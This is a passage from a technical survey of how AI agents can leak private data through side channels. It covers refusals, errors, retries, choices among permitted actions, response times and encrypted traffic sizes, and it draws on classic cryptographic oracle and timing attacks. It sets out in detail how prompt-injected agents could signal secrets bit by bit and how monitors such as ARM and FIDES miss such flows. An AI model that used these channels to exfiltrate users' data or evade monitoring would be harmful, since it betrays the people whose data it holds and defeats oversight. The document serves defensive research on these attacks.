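Many signals have more than two values. If an observer can distinguish *n* values, the signal carries at most log₂ *n* bits:

- A retry count from 0 to 10 has 11 values and carries at most 3.46 bits.
- A choice among eight approved replies carries at most 3 bits.
- Five distinct tool calls can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, which carry at most 6.9 bits.

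An observer who sees all three signals in the same run can distinguish up to 11 × 8 × 120 = 10,560 combinations. This is more than the number of possible door codes, so a single run could in principle reveal the whole code even if no message contains any of its digits.

These are upper limits, and actual leaks are often far smaller. If the order of the calls never depends on the code, it reveals nothing about the code. Signals can also overlap. Shannon showed that the entropy of two events together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals that sum only if the events are independent. If the assistant always sends the same apology after a retry, the apology adds nothing to what the retry showed. The limits also assume that an observer can work out which codes fit each combination, however much computing that takes.

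The rate also depends on how long each signal takes. Shannon defines capacity per unit of time by counting how many different sequences of signals fit into a long period. Suppose a prompt reply takes half a minute, a late one takes a full minute, and each exchange starts as soon as the last one ends. A sender who uses both equally often conveys 1.33 bits a minute. Replying promptly about 62% of the time raises this to 1.39 bits a minute, the highest possible rate. Slower replies would lower the rate, but the door code contains only 13.3 bits, so the outsider could still learn it by waiting longer.

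### Noise and repetition

A reply may be late because the mail server is busy, so an observer who takes every late reply for a "yes" will sometimes be wrong. Shannon considers a source that sends 1,000 yes-or-no symbols a second, with noise flipping one in a hundred. On average, 990 symbols a second arrive correctly, but the receiver gets only 919 bits of information a second because it does not know which symbols are wrong. If noise flips half of them, the receiver learns nothing, even though half the symbols are still right by chance.

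If a signal is wrong with probability *f*, its capacity is

1 + *f* log₂ *f* + (1 − *f*) log₂ (1 − *f*)

bits per use. For a signal that is wrong 10% of the time this comes to 0.53 bits. The gain in guessing is larger. An observer who at first thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely goes from a 50% chance of being right to 90%, and log₂ (90/50) = 0.85 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) makes this comparison for any error rate and concludes that the Shannon capacity of a side channel does not necessarily limit its leakage. A defender who adds noise until the capacity looks small may have done less to stop a single good guess than the figure suggests.

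The same arithmetic converts the success rates that Liang and colleagues reported for web agents into min-entropy leakage, relative to the 25% expected from luck. Guesses based on the agent's choice were right about 93% of the time, so the choice leaked at least 1.9 bits per task out of a possible 2. Timing, at 51%, leaked about 1 bit, and message size, at 26%, leaked almost nothing.

Observers can also overcome noise by reading the same signal several times. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, works through a channel that flips 10% of its bits. Sending each bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the errors to about 3%. His formula gives 0.9% for five readings, and about 60 readings would bring the error down to one in 10¹⁵. Applied to the 14 halving questions, repetition has this effect:

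| Readings per question | Answers that are wrong | Total readings | Chance of getting the whole code right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14 | 23% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 42 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 70 | 89% |

An outsider who can adapt to earlier answers needs fewer readings. Stopping once three readings agree gives the same result as taking all five, but needs only 3.3 readings on average, so recovering the code takes about 46 readings instead of 70. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* analyzes such attackers in general and computes their best strategy by working backwards from the last question.

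Suitable encoding is more efficient than repetition. Shannon proved that it lets a sender get arbitrarily close to the capacity of a noisy channel with as few errors as desired. At 0.53 bits per use, 13.3 bits correspond to about 25 uses, though that figure is a limit for long messages. An accidental leak has no deliberate sender to do the encoding, so the observer has to rely on repetition.

All these figures assume that errors are independent. If the model misreads the worker's email in the same way every time, five readings give an observer no more information than one. To estimate how quickly an observer could average out the noise, an operator therefore needs to measure repeated runs on the same data, because the error rate of a single run doesn't show whether errors repeat.

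### Runs, sessions and users

A rule that limits every tool call or reply to one bit does not limit the total. Each answer can double the number of possibilities the outsider can distinguish, so 14 one-bit replies can reveal the door code. The budget that Metere gives each destination refills over time, which limits how fast data can leak but not how much leaks over a year.

Leaked information adds up across sessions. A new session clears the assistant's conversation, but the outsider keeps the earlier answers and the code in the mailbox stays the same. At one email a day, the outsider has the code within two weeks. Changing the code makes the old answers useless, provided the new code does not depend on the old one.

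A per-user limit fails when several people hold the same secret. If 14 employees have the door code in their mailboxes, an outsider can ask each of their assistants one yes-or-no question. Each assistant reveals at most one bit, but the outsider can still work out the code by combining the answers. An attacker can get around a per-correspondent limit in the same way by writing from 14 addresses.

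When each person has a separate secret, the total amount leaked grows with the number of people. Leaking at most one bit about each of 10,000 customers can reveal up to 10,000 bits in total. Whether this is worse than leaking 13.3 bits about a door depends on what the customers' bits reveal.

Adding up the capacities of all the runs gives a safe upper limit on the information leaked, but that limit can be far above the actual amount. Five readings of a yes-or-no answer, each wrong 10% of the time, have a combined capacity of 2.65 bits, yet they cannot reveal more than the one bit the answer contains. It is therefore more useful to total the leakage for each secret, across every run, session and user that can expose it.

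### Diagnoses and keys

A random 256-bit encryption key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. One yes-or-no answer doubles the chance of guessing it, from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to 2⁻²⁵⁵, which is still too small to be useful. Even after 128 reliable answers that each halve the remaining possibilities, 128 bits are still unknown. To learn the whole key, an outsider needs 256 reliable answers, or at least about 480 if each is wrong 10% of the time. Testing one value at a time would take impossibly long. Limiting the rate of leakage can protect such a key well, especially if the operator replaces it before an outsider collects enough answers.

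If the worker's diagnosis is a single yes-or-no fact, one reliable answer reveals it completely, even though the leak is small when measured in bits. When one person in a hundred has the illness, the entropy of the diagnosis is only 0.08 bits, so no signal can leak more than that in mutual information. The min-entropy leakage is even smaller, at 0.0145 bits, because an observer who assumes that everyone is healthy is already right 99% of the time. Both measures average over everyone the observer might have asked about, and most of those people are healthy. But for a person who is ill, the answer raises the observer's estimate of the chance of illness from 1% to 100%. For facts like this, an operator should ask how the most revealing answer would affect the person concerned.

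Noise protects a rare fact better than it protects a random code. MacKay shows that each reading multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by (1 − *f*)/*f*, where *f* is the error rate. With a 10% error rate, that factor is 9. One "yes" about the illness raises its probability from 1% to only 8.3%, because false alarms from healthy people outnumber true ones. Measured by min-entropy, such a reading leaks nothing, since the observer's best guess is "healthy" whatever the signal, even though a "yes" gives more reason for suspicion.

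This protection weakens with repetition and with prior knowledge. For a stranger, three "yes" readings in a row raise the probability of illness to 88%, while three out of five raise it to only 8.3%. Going with the majority is the best rule only if both answers were equally likely to begin with. A colleague who has noticed the worker's absences and already puts the probability of illness at 50% reaches 90% after a single "yes".

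## Evidence from older systems: error messages, response times and blind queries

The outsider in the door-code example needed 14 reliable answers, or a few dozen noisy ones. Between 1996 and 2013, researchers showed that ordinary servers and cryptographic programs leaked such answers through error messages and response times, and that enough answers could reveal an encrypted message or a whole private key. Cryptographers call such a system an oracle because its responses reveal the answer to a question about hidden data, often only a yes or a no.

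### The format check in RSA

With RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a server's public key, but decrypting it requires the server's private key. Under PKCS #1, the standard in use in 1998, the sender first padded the message into a block made up of the bytes 00 and 02, at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and the message. If a decrypted block did not have this format, the server typically returned an error.

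Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) showed that an attacker can decrypt an intercepted message if the server returns an error whenever a decrypted message has the wrong format. RSA lets the attacker multiply the hidden message by a chosen number without knowing the message. If the server accepts the product, the product begins with the bytes 00 02 and therefore lies in a narrow range, which rules out most values of the original message. After a few acceptances, the attacker can choose multipliers so that each further acceptance roughly halves the remaining range.

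Bleichenbacher expected the attack to need about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. His tests took between 300,000 and 2 million, using an oracle he had written himself instead of a commercial server. By his figures, a random block passes the check about once in 364,000 tries, so the first few acceptances take around 1.1 million queries and all the later halving takes only about 11,000. Small details of the set-up can greatly change the number of queries needed. If the key were one bit longer than a whole number of bytes, about 2¹³ queries, or 8,000, would be enough.

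SSL 3.0, the forerunner of the TLS protocol that protects web traffic, was vulnerable to this attack. The client had to prove that it knew the secret it had sent, which an attacker could not do, but this proof came after the server had already revealed whether the format was correct. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers and reported the results to Bleichenbacher. One server checked only the format. Another made further checks but returned a different error for each kind of failure, so an attacker could still tell whether the format was correct. The third revealed nothing through its errors.

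### Vaudenay's padding oracle

Many protocols encrypted most of their traffic in CBC mode, which handles a message in blocks of fixed size. The sender fills the last block with one byte of value 1, or two bytes of value 2, and so on, and the receiver checks this padding after decryption. Changing a byte of one encrypted block predictably changes the matching byte of the next decrypted block. An attacker can therefore submit altered versions of one block until the receiver accepts the padding, which reveals the last byte of the next block, and then work backwards through its other bytes.

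*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) calculates that an attacker can work out an eight-byte block in an average of 1,024 tries. The padding check lets the attacker test each byte separately, and a byte, which has 256 possible values, takes 128 tries on average. Guessing all eight bytes at once would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ tries.

How far an attacker could get depended on what the receiver did after an error:

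- WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent a warning and usually kept the connection open, because reconnecting was expensive for a phone. The attacker could simply go on asking.
- TLS 1.0 ended the session at the first padding error. Vaudenay calls this a "bomb oracle". The attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the last byte and loses the session if the guess is wrong.
- IPsec, which protects traffic between networks, discarded the message and wrote an entry in a log. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that the receiver's silence, or the auditor's reaction to the log, could still give an attacker the one bit.

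### One error message, two response times

Encrypted messages usually contain an authentication code, which is a checksum, computed with a secret key, that shows whether anyone has altered the message. TLS 1.0 returned different errors for bad padding and a wrong code. SSL 3.0 used the same error for both, although Vaudenay thought it debatable whether a client could still tell the two cases apart.

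AlFardan and Paterson recount in *Lucky Thirteen* (2013) that Canvel and colleagues used response time to distinguish padding errors from authentication errors in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL skipped the authentication check when the padding was wrong, so the error arrived sooner. Each error aborted the session, so Canvel and colleagues attacked a secret that appears in the same place in many sessions, such as a password that a program resends whenever it reconnects.

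TLS 1.1 and 1.2 therefore required servers to report the same error for bad padding and failed authentication, and to perform the authentication check even when the padding was bad. A server can't tell where the message ends if the padding is bad, so the standards recommended treating the padding as if it had zero length. The drafters knew this left a small timing difference but did not believe anyone could exploit it.

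AlFardan and Paterson did exploit it. The check processes a message in 64-byte chunks, and valid padding can shorten the message just enough to save one step, which takes less than a microsecond. From a machine on the server's local network, they recovered one byte, given the byte next to it, in 93% of attempts with 2¹⁵ sessions (about 33,000) and in all attempts with twice as many. They estimated that recovering a whole 16-byte block would take about 2²³ sessions (8.4 million), most of them for the first two bytes. They did not try this because the first two bytes would have taken about 64 hours, and they called the basic attack a theoretical threat.

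They had more success with DTLS, a variant of TLS for uses such as voice calls. A DTLS session can continue after an error, so the attacker can send many copies of the same packet in quick succession to make the delays add up. With 2¹⁹ trials, or about 520,000, they recovered two bytes 93% of the time. They considered the attack practical even from a distance, but ran all their experiments on a local network. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) called it "borderline practical".

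Vaudenay had already proposed a better repair in 2002, which was to check a message's authenticity before its padding. The server then rejects an altered message without revealing anything about its padding. TLS was designed to make these checks in the opposite order, as ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains, and changing a protocol that every browser and server uses takes years. The designers eventually responded to Bleichenbacher's attack by removing the operation it exploited. According to *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022), TLS 1.3 no longer lets a client send a shared key encrypted with RSA.

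### Reading a key from running times

An attacker can learn from response times even when a server returns no errors. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) studied programs that work through a private key a bit or two at a time and perform an extra multiplication for some values. The time a multiplication takes also depends on the input, which the attacker knows, so the total times reveal more than roughly how many bits are 1. For each guess at the next bit, the attacker can calculate how long that step would have taken with each input and subtract this from the measured total. The remaining times vary less if the guess is correct and more if it is wrong. After a wrong guess, guesses at later bits also fail to reduce the variation, so the attacker notices the mistake and can go back.

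Kocher tested this on a personal computer with a real cryptographic toolkit. The time for one multiplication typically varied by about 12 microseconds, and the time for the whole operation by about 235 microseconds. With 250 timings, he could still tell the correct guess from a wrong one 88.5% of the time. The timings were accurate and were not taken over a network.

In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh recovered the 1,024-bit private key of a server running OpenSSL by measuring its response times from another building on their campus, through three routers. Many engineers had assumed that a busy web server's other work would hide small timing differences. Brumley and Boneh sent the server chosen numbers to decrypt. The decryption time changed slightly depending on whether a number was just above or just below one of the key's two secret prime factors, so they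 could search for that factor bit by bit. Once they had half of its bits, a known algorithm supplied the rest. The attack took about a million queries and two hours.

Kocher had already recommended a defence called blinding. The server multiplies each input by a secret random number before using the private key and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker does not know which number the server is working on. OpenSSL included blinding as an option, but common applications did not switch it on. The vulnerability record, CIRCL's *CVE-2003-0147* (2003), describes the flaw as a failure to use blinding by default.

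Kocher had less confidence in random delays. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the timing noise. If an attack works with 1,000 measurements when times vary by 10 milliseconds, a random delay that varies by one second raises that to about 10 million. That would stop most attackers, but Kocher did not consider it adequate protection for a key, and the delay would slow every legitimate request by several seconds. AlFardan and Paterson also found random delays "surprisingly ineffective".

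### How small a delay an outsider can detect

Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, measured how much a network obscures differences in a server's response time. Their server waited for a requested time before replying, with 46 waits ranging from 100 nanoseconds to 8 milliseconds. Eight machines on the local network each took up to 27,000 measurements of every wait. Machines across the internet took between 13,500 and 68,000 each, depending on the data set.

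They then simulated an attacker who has to decide whether two requests take the same time:

| Connection | Measurements | Smallest difference the attacker could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | 1,000 | 200 nanoseconds |
| Internet | 1,000 | 30 microseconds |

A low percentile of the response times worked much better than the average, because a few very late packets distort the average. The number of network hops had no significant effect on the noise that remained. The test conditions were favourable, since the server was otherwise idle and always took the same time over the same request. The results are also consistent with the earlier attack, which Crosby and colleagues say took roughly 1.4 million queries and worked on a local network but not across the internet.

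### Blind SQL injection

Blind SQL injection is the closest older analogy to an agent that reads email from strangers, because the attacker writes the question that the system answers. In the attacks on encryption, the server's designers had fixed the question in advance, such as whether a block has valid padding.

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A shop's website might build a query by inserting a visitor's search term into it. If the site does this carelessly, a visitor can type text that the database interprets as part of the query. The visitor can use this to add a condition about any record the site can read, including other customers' records. In the blind version of this attack, the site never displays those records, but it lists some products if the added condition is true and reports "no results" if it is false. The visitor can then recover a hidden value by halving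 the range with each query, as with the door code.

Even if the two pages are identical, the attacker can use response time to learn the answer, by phrasing the condition so that the database does slow work only when it is true. The lasting fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a fixed query and passes the visitor's text separately, as data. Nobody can yet separate instructions from data this way in a language model.

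In the mailbox assistant, the calendar corresponds to the hidden records, and the visit to the directions page corresponds to the product list. Unlike a database, which evaluates a condition exactly and gives the same result each time, a model may misread the condition, ignore it or give a different result the next time. But a model can also evaluate conditions that an ordinary database can't, such as whether a letter from a doctor contains bad news.

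### Which lessons carry over to agents

Repeated attempts can add up to a larger leak in agent systems too. Canvel and colleagues succeeded against a TLS server that closed the connection after every error, because the client sent the same password again in the next session. The door code in the worker's mailbox also stays the same from one email to the next. Agent software often reports an error to the model and lets it try something else, which makes it more like WTLS or DTLS, where the attacker could keep sending queries after an error.

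Attacks that need very many queries are impractical against an email agent. At half a minute per reply, the million queries in Bleichenbacher's attack would take about a year, and someone would notice the emails. But a single informative answer is enough to reveal a clinic appointment. Bleichenbacher needed so many queries because the server always answered the same question, and the answer was nearly always "no". An outsider who can choose the question the agent answers can halve the range of possible values each time.

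Model calls are slow and their duration varies, so the microsecond differences that Crosby and colleagues detected would be lost in the noise. But an agent's delays can be far larger, and the half-minute delay in the clinic example is a million times the 30 microseconds that Crosby and colleagues could detect over the internet. Suppose the assistant's reply times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds, and the observer knows the average time with and without the delay. The observer can then recognise a half-minute delay from a single reply, with an error rate of about 0.1%. For a 2% error rate, the observer would need about 420 independent replies to recognise a one-second delay and about 42,000 to recognise a delay of a tenth of a second. The variation in real services would have to be measured.

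Unlike the servers in these attacks, an agent can also help send the signal. The nearest precedent is a variant of Lucky Thirteen in which the victim's browser has downloaded a malicious script. The script opens all the sessions and positions a secret cookie so that only one byte is unknown at a time. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this would reduce the number of sessions needed to about 2¹³, or 8,000, for each byte of the cookie. A model under prompt injection could help an attacker much more, because it can choose which signal to give and how strong to make it. By Kocher's rule, an attacker needs only a hundredth as many readings if the delay is ten times as long.

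This freedom also limits what the old repairs can do. Merging error messages failed in TLS because response times still differed. An agent that returns the same error for every failure can still choose between pages, replies and silence. Blinding works because RSA's algebra lets the server remove the random factor afterwards, but nobody knows how to scramble the meaning of an email and restore it in the reply. Vaudenay's rule about order is easier to adapt. A server that rejects an altered message before examining its padding produces no result that depends on the secret. Similarly, an assistant that chooses its visible actions before it opens the calendar cannot reveal the calendar through that choice.

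## Tests of refusals, errors, retries and permitted choices in agents

The attacks on encryption relied on servers that reported an error and then accepted another query. Agent software often allows this too, so an agent's visible behavior after a refusal or an error may depend on private data.

### Causality laundering

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) studies leaks through refusals. An attacker gets the agent to attempt a forbidden action. The agent learns something from the refusal and passes it on in a later tool call that looks harmless.

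In Chinaei's threat model, a single agent reaches the outside world only through tool calls, and a monitor checks each call before it runs. The user is honest. The attacker cannot change the agent's code, its system prompt or the monitor, but controls some of what the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a supplier's description of its tool. The attacker wins if untrusted data or an earlier refusal influences a sensitive call, such as sending an email, without the operator's policy authorising it.

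Causality laundering has a four-part definition. The monitor refuses a call, a later call has a visible effect, no returned data connects the two, and the later call would have been different without the refusal. Taint tracking misses this pattern because it follows returned data, and a refused call returns none. Chinaei describes three variants:

- *Denial inference exfiltration*: One refusal reveals one fact, such as the existence of a file, and the agent sends it out immediately.
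- *Multi-probe fingerprinting*: The agent tries many files or services and sends out the pattern of refusals. The pattern from *n* attempts carries at most *n* bits.
- *Laundered composition*: The agent makes a permitted call in between, for example to a calculator, so that the outgoing message has no obvious connection to the refusal.

### What a refusal reveals

In Chinaei's main example, injected text tells the agent to read `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps scrambled passwords, and then send an email saying the file exists. The monitor refuses the read because the file is on a list of protected paths.

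This refusal tells the agent only that the operator's policy protects the path, not that the file exists. The monitor checks the path before the tool runs, so it would refuse in the same way on a machine without the file. Chinaei says that the agent can infer the file's existence if the reason given is "permission denied" instead of "file not found". This holds only if something has looked for the file before replying.

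| How the system handles a forbidden request | Reply if the record exists | Reply if it does not | What the reply reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the name against a rule first | Refused | Refused | The policy |
| Looks for the record, then checks permission | Permission denied | Not found | Whether the record exists |
| Does the same and gives a detailed reason | Permission denied: medical | Not found | Whether it exists, and its category |

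The mailbox assistant would have this problem if its calendar tool returned "you may not view this entry" for Thursday and "no entries" for Wednesday. Returning the same response in both cases would fix it, as long as both responses took the same time.

An attacker may still find the policy useful, because a list of protected files shows where to look next. Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong and colleagues in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them. This makes it plausible that live models draw conclusions from refusals, but those agents learned about the security system, not about anyone's private data.

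### How ARM links a refusal to the next call

Chinaei's monitor, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of the session that shows which calls produced which data and which later calls used it. ARM also records every call it refuses and links the refusal to the next tool call. Nobody can see which later actions a refusal influenced, so ARM treats the next call as influenced. Before each call, ARM searches the graph for such a link and, if it finds one, refuses the call with the reason "causality laundering detected".

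The published algorithm starts a link only when ARM refuses a call. If ARM allows the call and the file system returns "permission denied", the algorithm starts no link, even though this error reveals whether a file exists. ARM's own refusals often depend only on a path or a tool's name, but some depend on private data, for instance when ARM finds what looks like an access key in a call's arguments.

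Under a literal reading of the algorithm, a single refusal would also block everything the agent tried for the rest of the session. ARM records every refusal, including those it makes because of a link, and each one starts a new link. This would stop fingerprinting and the calculator detour, but it would also stop the user's own task. Chinaei does not discuss this and warns that delayed chains may escape detection, which could happen only if some refusals started no new link.

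Blocking the next call after a refusal can create a leak, as aborting a run can in FIDES. If ARM refuses to copy a note containing an access key into a colleague's folder, it then also blocks the acknowledgement of an outsider's email, and the outsider may infer the refusal from the missing reply.

### Three scripted scenarios

Chinaei compared two versions of the monitor. They had the same limits on paths, message length, credentials and permissions, and differed only in the layer that traces where data came from. The baseline version of this layer checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, while ARM's version searched the graph. Each version faced three scripted attacks:

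- After a refused attempt to read the password file, the agent sends an email saying that the file exists.
- An untrusted email asks for a $50,000 transfer. The agent rewrites the request with a formatting tool and sends it to the finance department.
- A contact record contains a trusted name and an untrusted email address, and the agent writes to that address.

In all three cases, the baseline allowed the final call and ARM blocked it. ARM's median check time was less than a millisecond over 100 runs per scenario.

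Only the password-file scenario tests leaks through refusals. Chinaei designed each scenario so that one of ARM's extra features would decide the result. The results confirm that these features work as described, but they do not show how often such attacks succeed or whether a full system such as FIDES would miss them. Chinaei calls the baseline deliberately minimal and reports no results with a live model choosing the calls. Chinaei also does not measure false alarms, but acknowledges that ARM may block a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal.

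Results for KAIROS, the monitor that can hold an action until more evidence arrives, suggest how much false alarms could reduce task completion. Hempel and colleagues tested a strict version that refused everything its policy could not approve. On AgentDojo without attacks, the completion rate fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. In tests with attacks, the attacks succeeded about as often as before. The strict version uses a different rule from ARM's, so these figures do not predict ARM's error rate.

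The normal version of KAIROS tells the agent which action it withheld and that the rest of the user's request still stands. Agents under attack completed 69.5% of their tasks with KAIROS and 59.8% without a defence, and Hempel and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the notice. ARM would block the first step an agent takes to recover after such a notice.

### Refusals by the model itself

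A model can also refuse a request without any monitor. This is riskier than a rule about paths, because the model may have the secret in its context when it decides. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested models that had to protect a secret string in their system prompt. An appendix compares how they responded to otherwise similar requests with and without a fragment of the secret.

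Xiaomi's MiMo model often refused when the fragment was present and complied when it was absent. Its refusals therefore helped confirm guesses about the secret, and some cited the secret as the reason. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, but a Gemini model did not.

The researchers repeated the test only a few times and read the model's replies directly. They showed that a live model's refusals can depend on hidden data, but an outsider might not see the same refusals once the model is part of an agent.

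### Exceptions and loop counts

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, discuss leaks from CaMeL, the defence in which a model writes a program before the system reads any untrusted text. An exception, the error a program raises when a step fails, can leak data. If the program raises it only when a secret meets some condition, whether the error occurs reveals one bit per run. The calendar's double-booking error leaks data this way when the assistant passes it on.

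One proposed defense replaces exceptions with an ordinary result that contains either a value or an error, and makes the program take the same steps at the same pace in both cases. The protection comes from taking the same steps, because with the new format alone the program could still read the error and send a different reply. Taking the same steps is difficult if the assistant cannot do its job after the error. For example, an assistant that could not reach the calendar would have to send the same reply as one that could.

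Tallam and Miller's other example is a loop that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number, so that the website's access log reveals the number. They suggest three remedies:

- *A strict mode* blocks actions that change data, or asks the user to confirm them, whenever a secret controls the length of a loop. Fetching a page changes nothing on the user's side, so this mode would stop their own example only if the operator counted an entry in a stranger's log as a change.
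- *A cap on the number of repetitions* limits the leak. With at most three visits, the log can show four different counts, which carry no more than two bits. The log still distinguishes zero from one, which may be all the outsider wants to know.
- *Batching* combines the repeated requests into one. This hides the count, but the size of the combined request may still reveal it, and the absence of any request reveals that the number was zero.

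Tallam and Miller argued from short examples and ran no side-channel experiment. Their reference list gives the wrong paper for CaMeL, so its other entries are worth checking. Garby and colleagues gave stronger evidence that CaMeL leaks through repeated failures by showing how an attacker could recover a whole secret through CaMeL's retry loop.

### How retries leak

Most retries have nothing to do with private data. A busy server may fail to answer three times in a row regardless of what is in the user's calendar. The number of retries reveals private data only if the chance of success depends on that data.

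Suppose the assistant opens the outsider's page and then looks up Thursday in the calendar. If the lookup times out, the software repeats both steps, so the outsider's log shows one visit per attempt. On an ordinary Thursday, 10% of lookups time out, but this rises to 50% if there is a clinic appointment, because the tool also has to load a large scanned letter.

| Visits in the log | Probability without an appointment | Probability with one | The odds of an appointment are multiplied by |
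|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 12.5% | 14 |

In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability *p*₁ when there is an appointment and *p*₀ when there is none, *k* visits multiply the odds of an appointment by

(*p*₁/*p*₀) × [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ᵏ⁻¹.

If the two probabilities are equal, this factor is always 1 and the retries reveal nothing. In the example, an outsider who initially gives an appointment a 50% chance raises that to 93% after seeing three visits. An outsider who starts at 1% reaches only 12%. For the outsider who starts at 50%, the leak averages only about 0.17 bits per task, because most runs end after one or two visits.

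Limiting the software to three attempts would not remove the signal. The log would then contain three visits on 25% of Thursdays with an appointment and 1% of those without. Opening the page once and repeating only the calendar lookup would be better. The outsider could no longer count the attempts, although the reply might still arrive late.

If the private data fully determines whether an attempt succeeds, the outsider has no noise to average out. Suppose the outsider proposes ten time slots, and the assistant tries them in order on the outsider's booking page until it finds one that is free in the calendar. The number of attempts shows which slot is the first free one.

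Liang and colleagues measured request counts in live agents, but their test page prompted agents to make different numbers of requests. They did not study retries after errors. The main sources of noise were caching and the merging of duplicate requests, which could also hide real retries from a website.

### Choosing between permitted actions

The evidence for leaks through an agent's choices is much better. In the four-reference test by Liang and colleagues, choice was the most reliable signal, at 93.8%. With 16 clearly different references, the figure fell to 50%.

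The choice nevertheless revealed more with 16 references than with 4, because random guessing would be right only 6.25% of the time instead of 25%. The leak, measured by min-entropy, rose from 1.9 to 3 bits. An outsider learned less from references that overlapped in meaning. With these, going from 4 to 16 lowered accuracy from 62% to 13% and reduced the leak slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.1 bits.

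Liang and colleagues then combined many such choices, starting with broad topics and moving to narrower ones. They tested four agents with three different models on 500 questions from the StackExchange websites. After about 6.5 rounds per question, they reconstructed its main concepts with an average F1 score of 0.89. This score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true concepts found. The average leaves out the roughly 6% of trials in which the agent gave no readable series of choices.

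In one set-up, the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones to check that the information came from those choices. The score fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the reconstruction model had not simply been guessing plausible questions.

The researchers also tested four existing defences, including FIDES, and none lowered the reconstruction scores by more than 0.03. This was to be expected for FIDES, because explicit secrecy permits implicit flows. The attacks depended on a link the researchers had added to pages the agent visited. The private information was the user's question, or interests revealed over several conversations, so the scores do not measure how much a mailbox assistant would reveal.

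*SPILLage* (2026) classifies the ways web agents share information that their task does not require. It distinguishes typed text from behaviour such as clicking, filtering and scrolling. It also distinguishes direct disclosures from those an observer must infer. For instance, an assistant looking for a meeting room might filter the results to show only rooms near a clinic.

### Doing nothing

An agent with only one permitted action still has a choice, because it can also do nothing. If the assistant may accept Thursday, propose Friday or stay silent, an outsider who expects an answer can distinguish three outcomes, which carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Removing the Friday reply would still leave two outcomes, which can carry up to one bit.

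In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a leak of this kind without any prompt injection. An outsider shares a document containing true and invented statements about someone's private life and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The agent does so without writing anything sensitive, but the remaining entries show the outsider which statements are true. Each entry works as a yes-or-no question, so a list of 20 can reveal up to 20 bits in one request. The outsider needs to know enough about the person to include true statements among the guesses.

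The researchers first tested this attack and two other new ones on a defence that instructs the model to check who is asking and get consent before sharing anything. The new attacks revealed 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks the defence was built to resist. The tests were simulated, and another language model judged what had leaked.

Shim and colleagues also tested the deletion attack on an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts. It revealed 34.7% of the private items despite an existing defence that uses a model to look for privacy violations. Their own defence, FlowSeal, reduced this to zero. FlowSeal uses a separate model to compare each outgoing change with the private records and can block the change. If it blocks every deletion, the document looks the same whichever entries are true, so the outsider learns nothing.

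### What researchers have measured

In the tests by Liang, Shim and their colleagues, an outsider probed the agent by offering a set of options or a list of guesses. The results therefore do not show how much an agent would reveal to someone who only watches it. Leaks through errors and retries have not been measured, even with active probing.

| Signal | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
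| Refusal by a monitor | One scripted scenario by Chinaei, plus the attack on CaMeL by Garby and colleagues | How often live agents pass on what they learn from a refusal, and how many harmless calls ARM blocks |
| Refusal by the model | A few repeated tests on three live models | Whether outsiders see the same pattern in a complete agent |
| Exception | Argument from examples by Tallam and Miller | Any measurement in a live agent |
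| Number of requests | Live tests by Liang and colleagues, with counts prompted by a web page | Loops whose length depends on a secret |
| Retries after errors | Calculation only | How strongly failures in real tools depend on private data |
| Choice of permitted action | Live tests by Liang and colleagues with four agents and three models | Private mailboxes and ordinary websites |
| Leaving something undone | Simulated and live tests by Shim and colleagues | Cases in which the outsider supplies no guesses |

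## Measurements of response time and encrypted traffic

An outsider who emails the mailbox assistant sees its replies and its visits to the outsider's website. Someone on the network path sees the encrypted traffic between the worker and the assistant, or between the assistant and the company that hosts its model. That person might work for an internet provider or a government, or be sitting in the same café as the worker. They cannot read the text, but they can often infer its subject, and sometimes part of its wording, from the size and timing of the traffic.

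### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides what a message contains but adds only a small, constant number of bytes to it. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant.

An observer can also count the packets and measure the gaps between them. This matters for language models because they produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready.

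Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *NETECHO* how to work out token lengths from DeepSeek's encrypted traffic. Its web chatbot sent each token in a separate packet with 102 bytes of fixed data, so subtracting 102 gave the token's length in characters. DeepSeek's API, the interface for other companies' programs, put up to three tokens in a packet, with about 264 bytes of fixed data per token. A packet of 804 bytes therefore held three tokens totalling 12 characters. A single length reveals little, but an answer produces hundreds of them, and according to McDonald and Bar Or, Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model could turn such a sequence back into plausible sentences.

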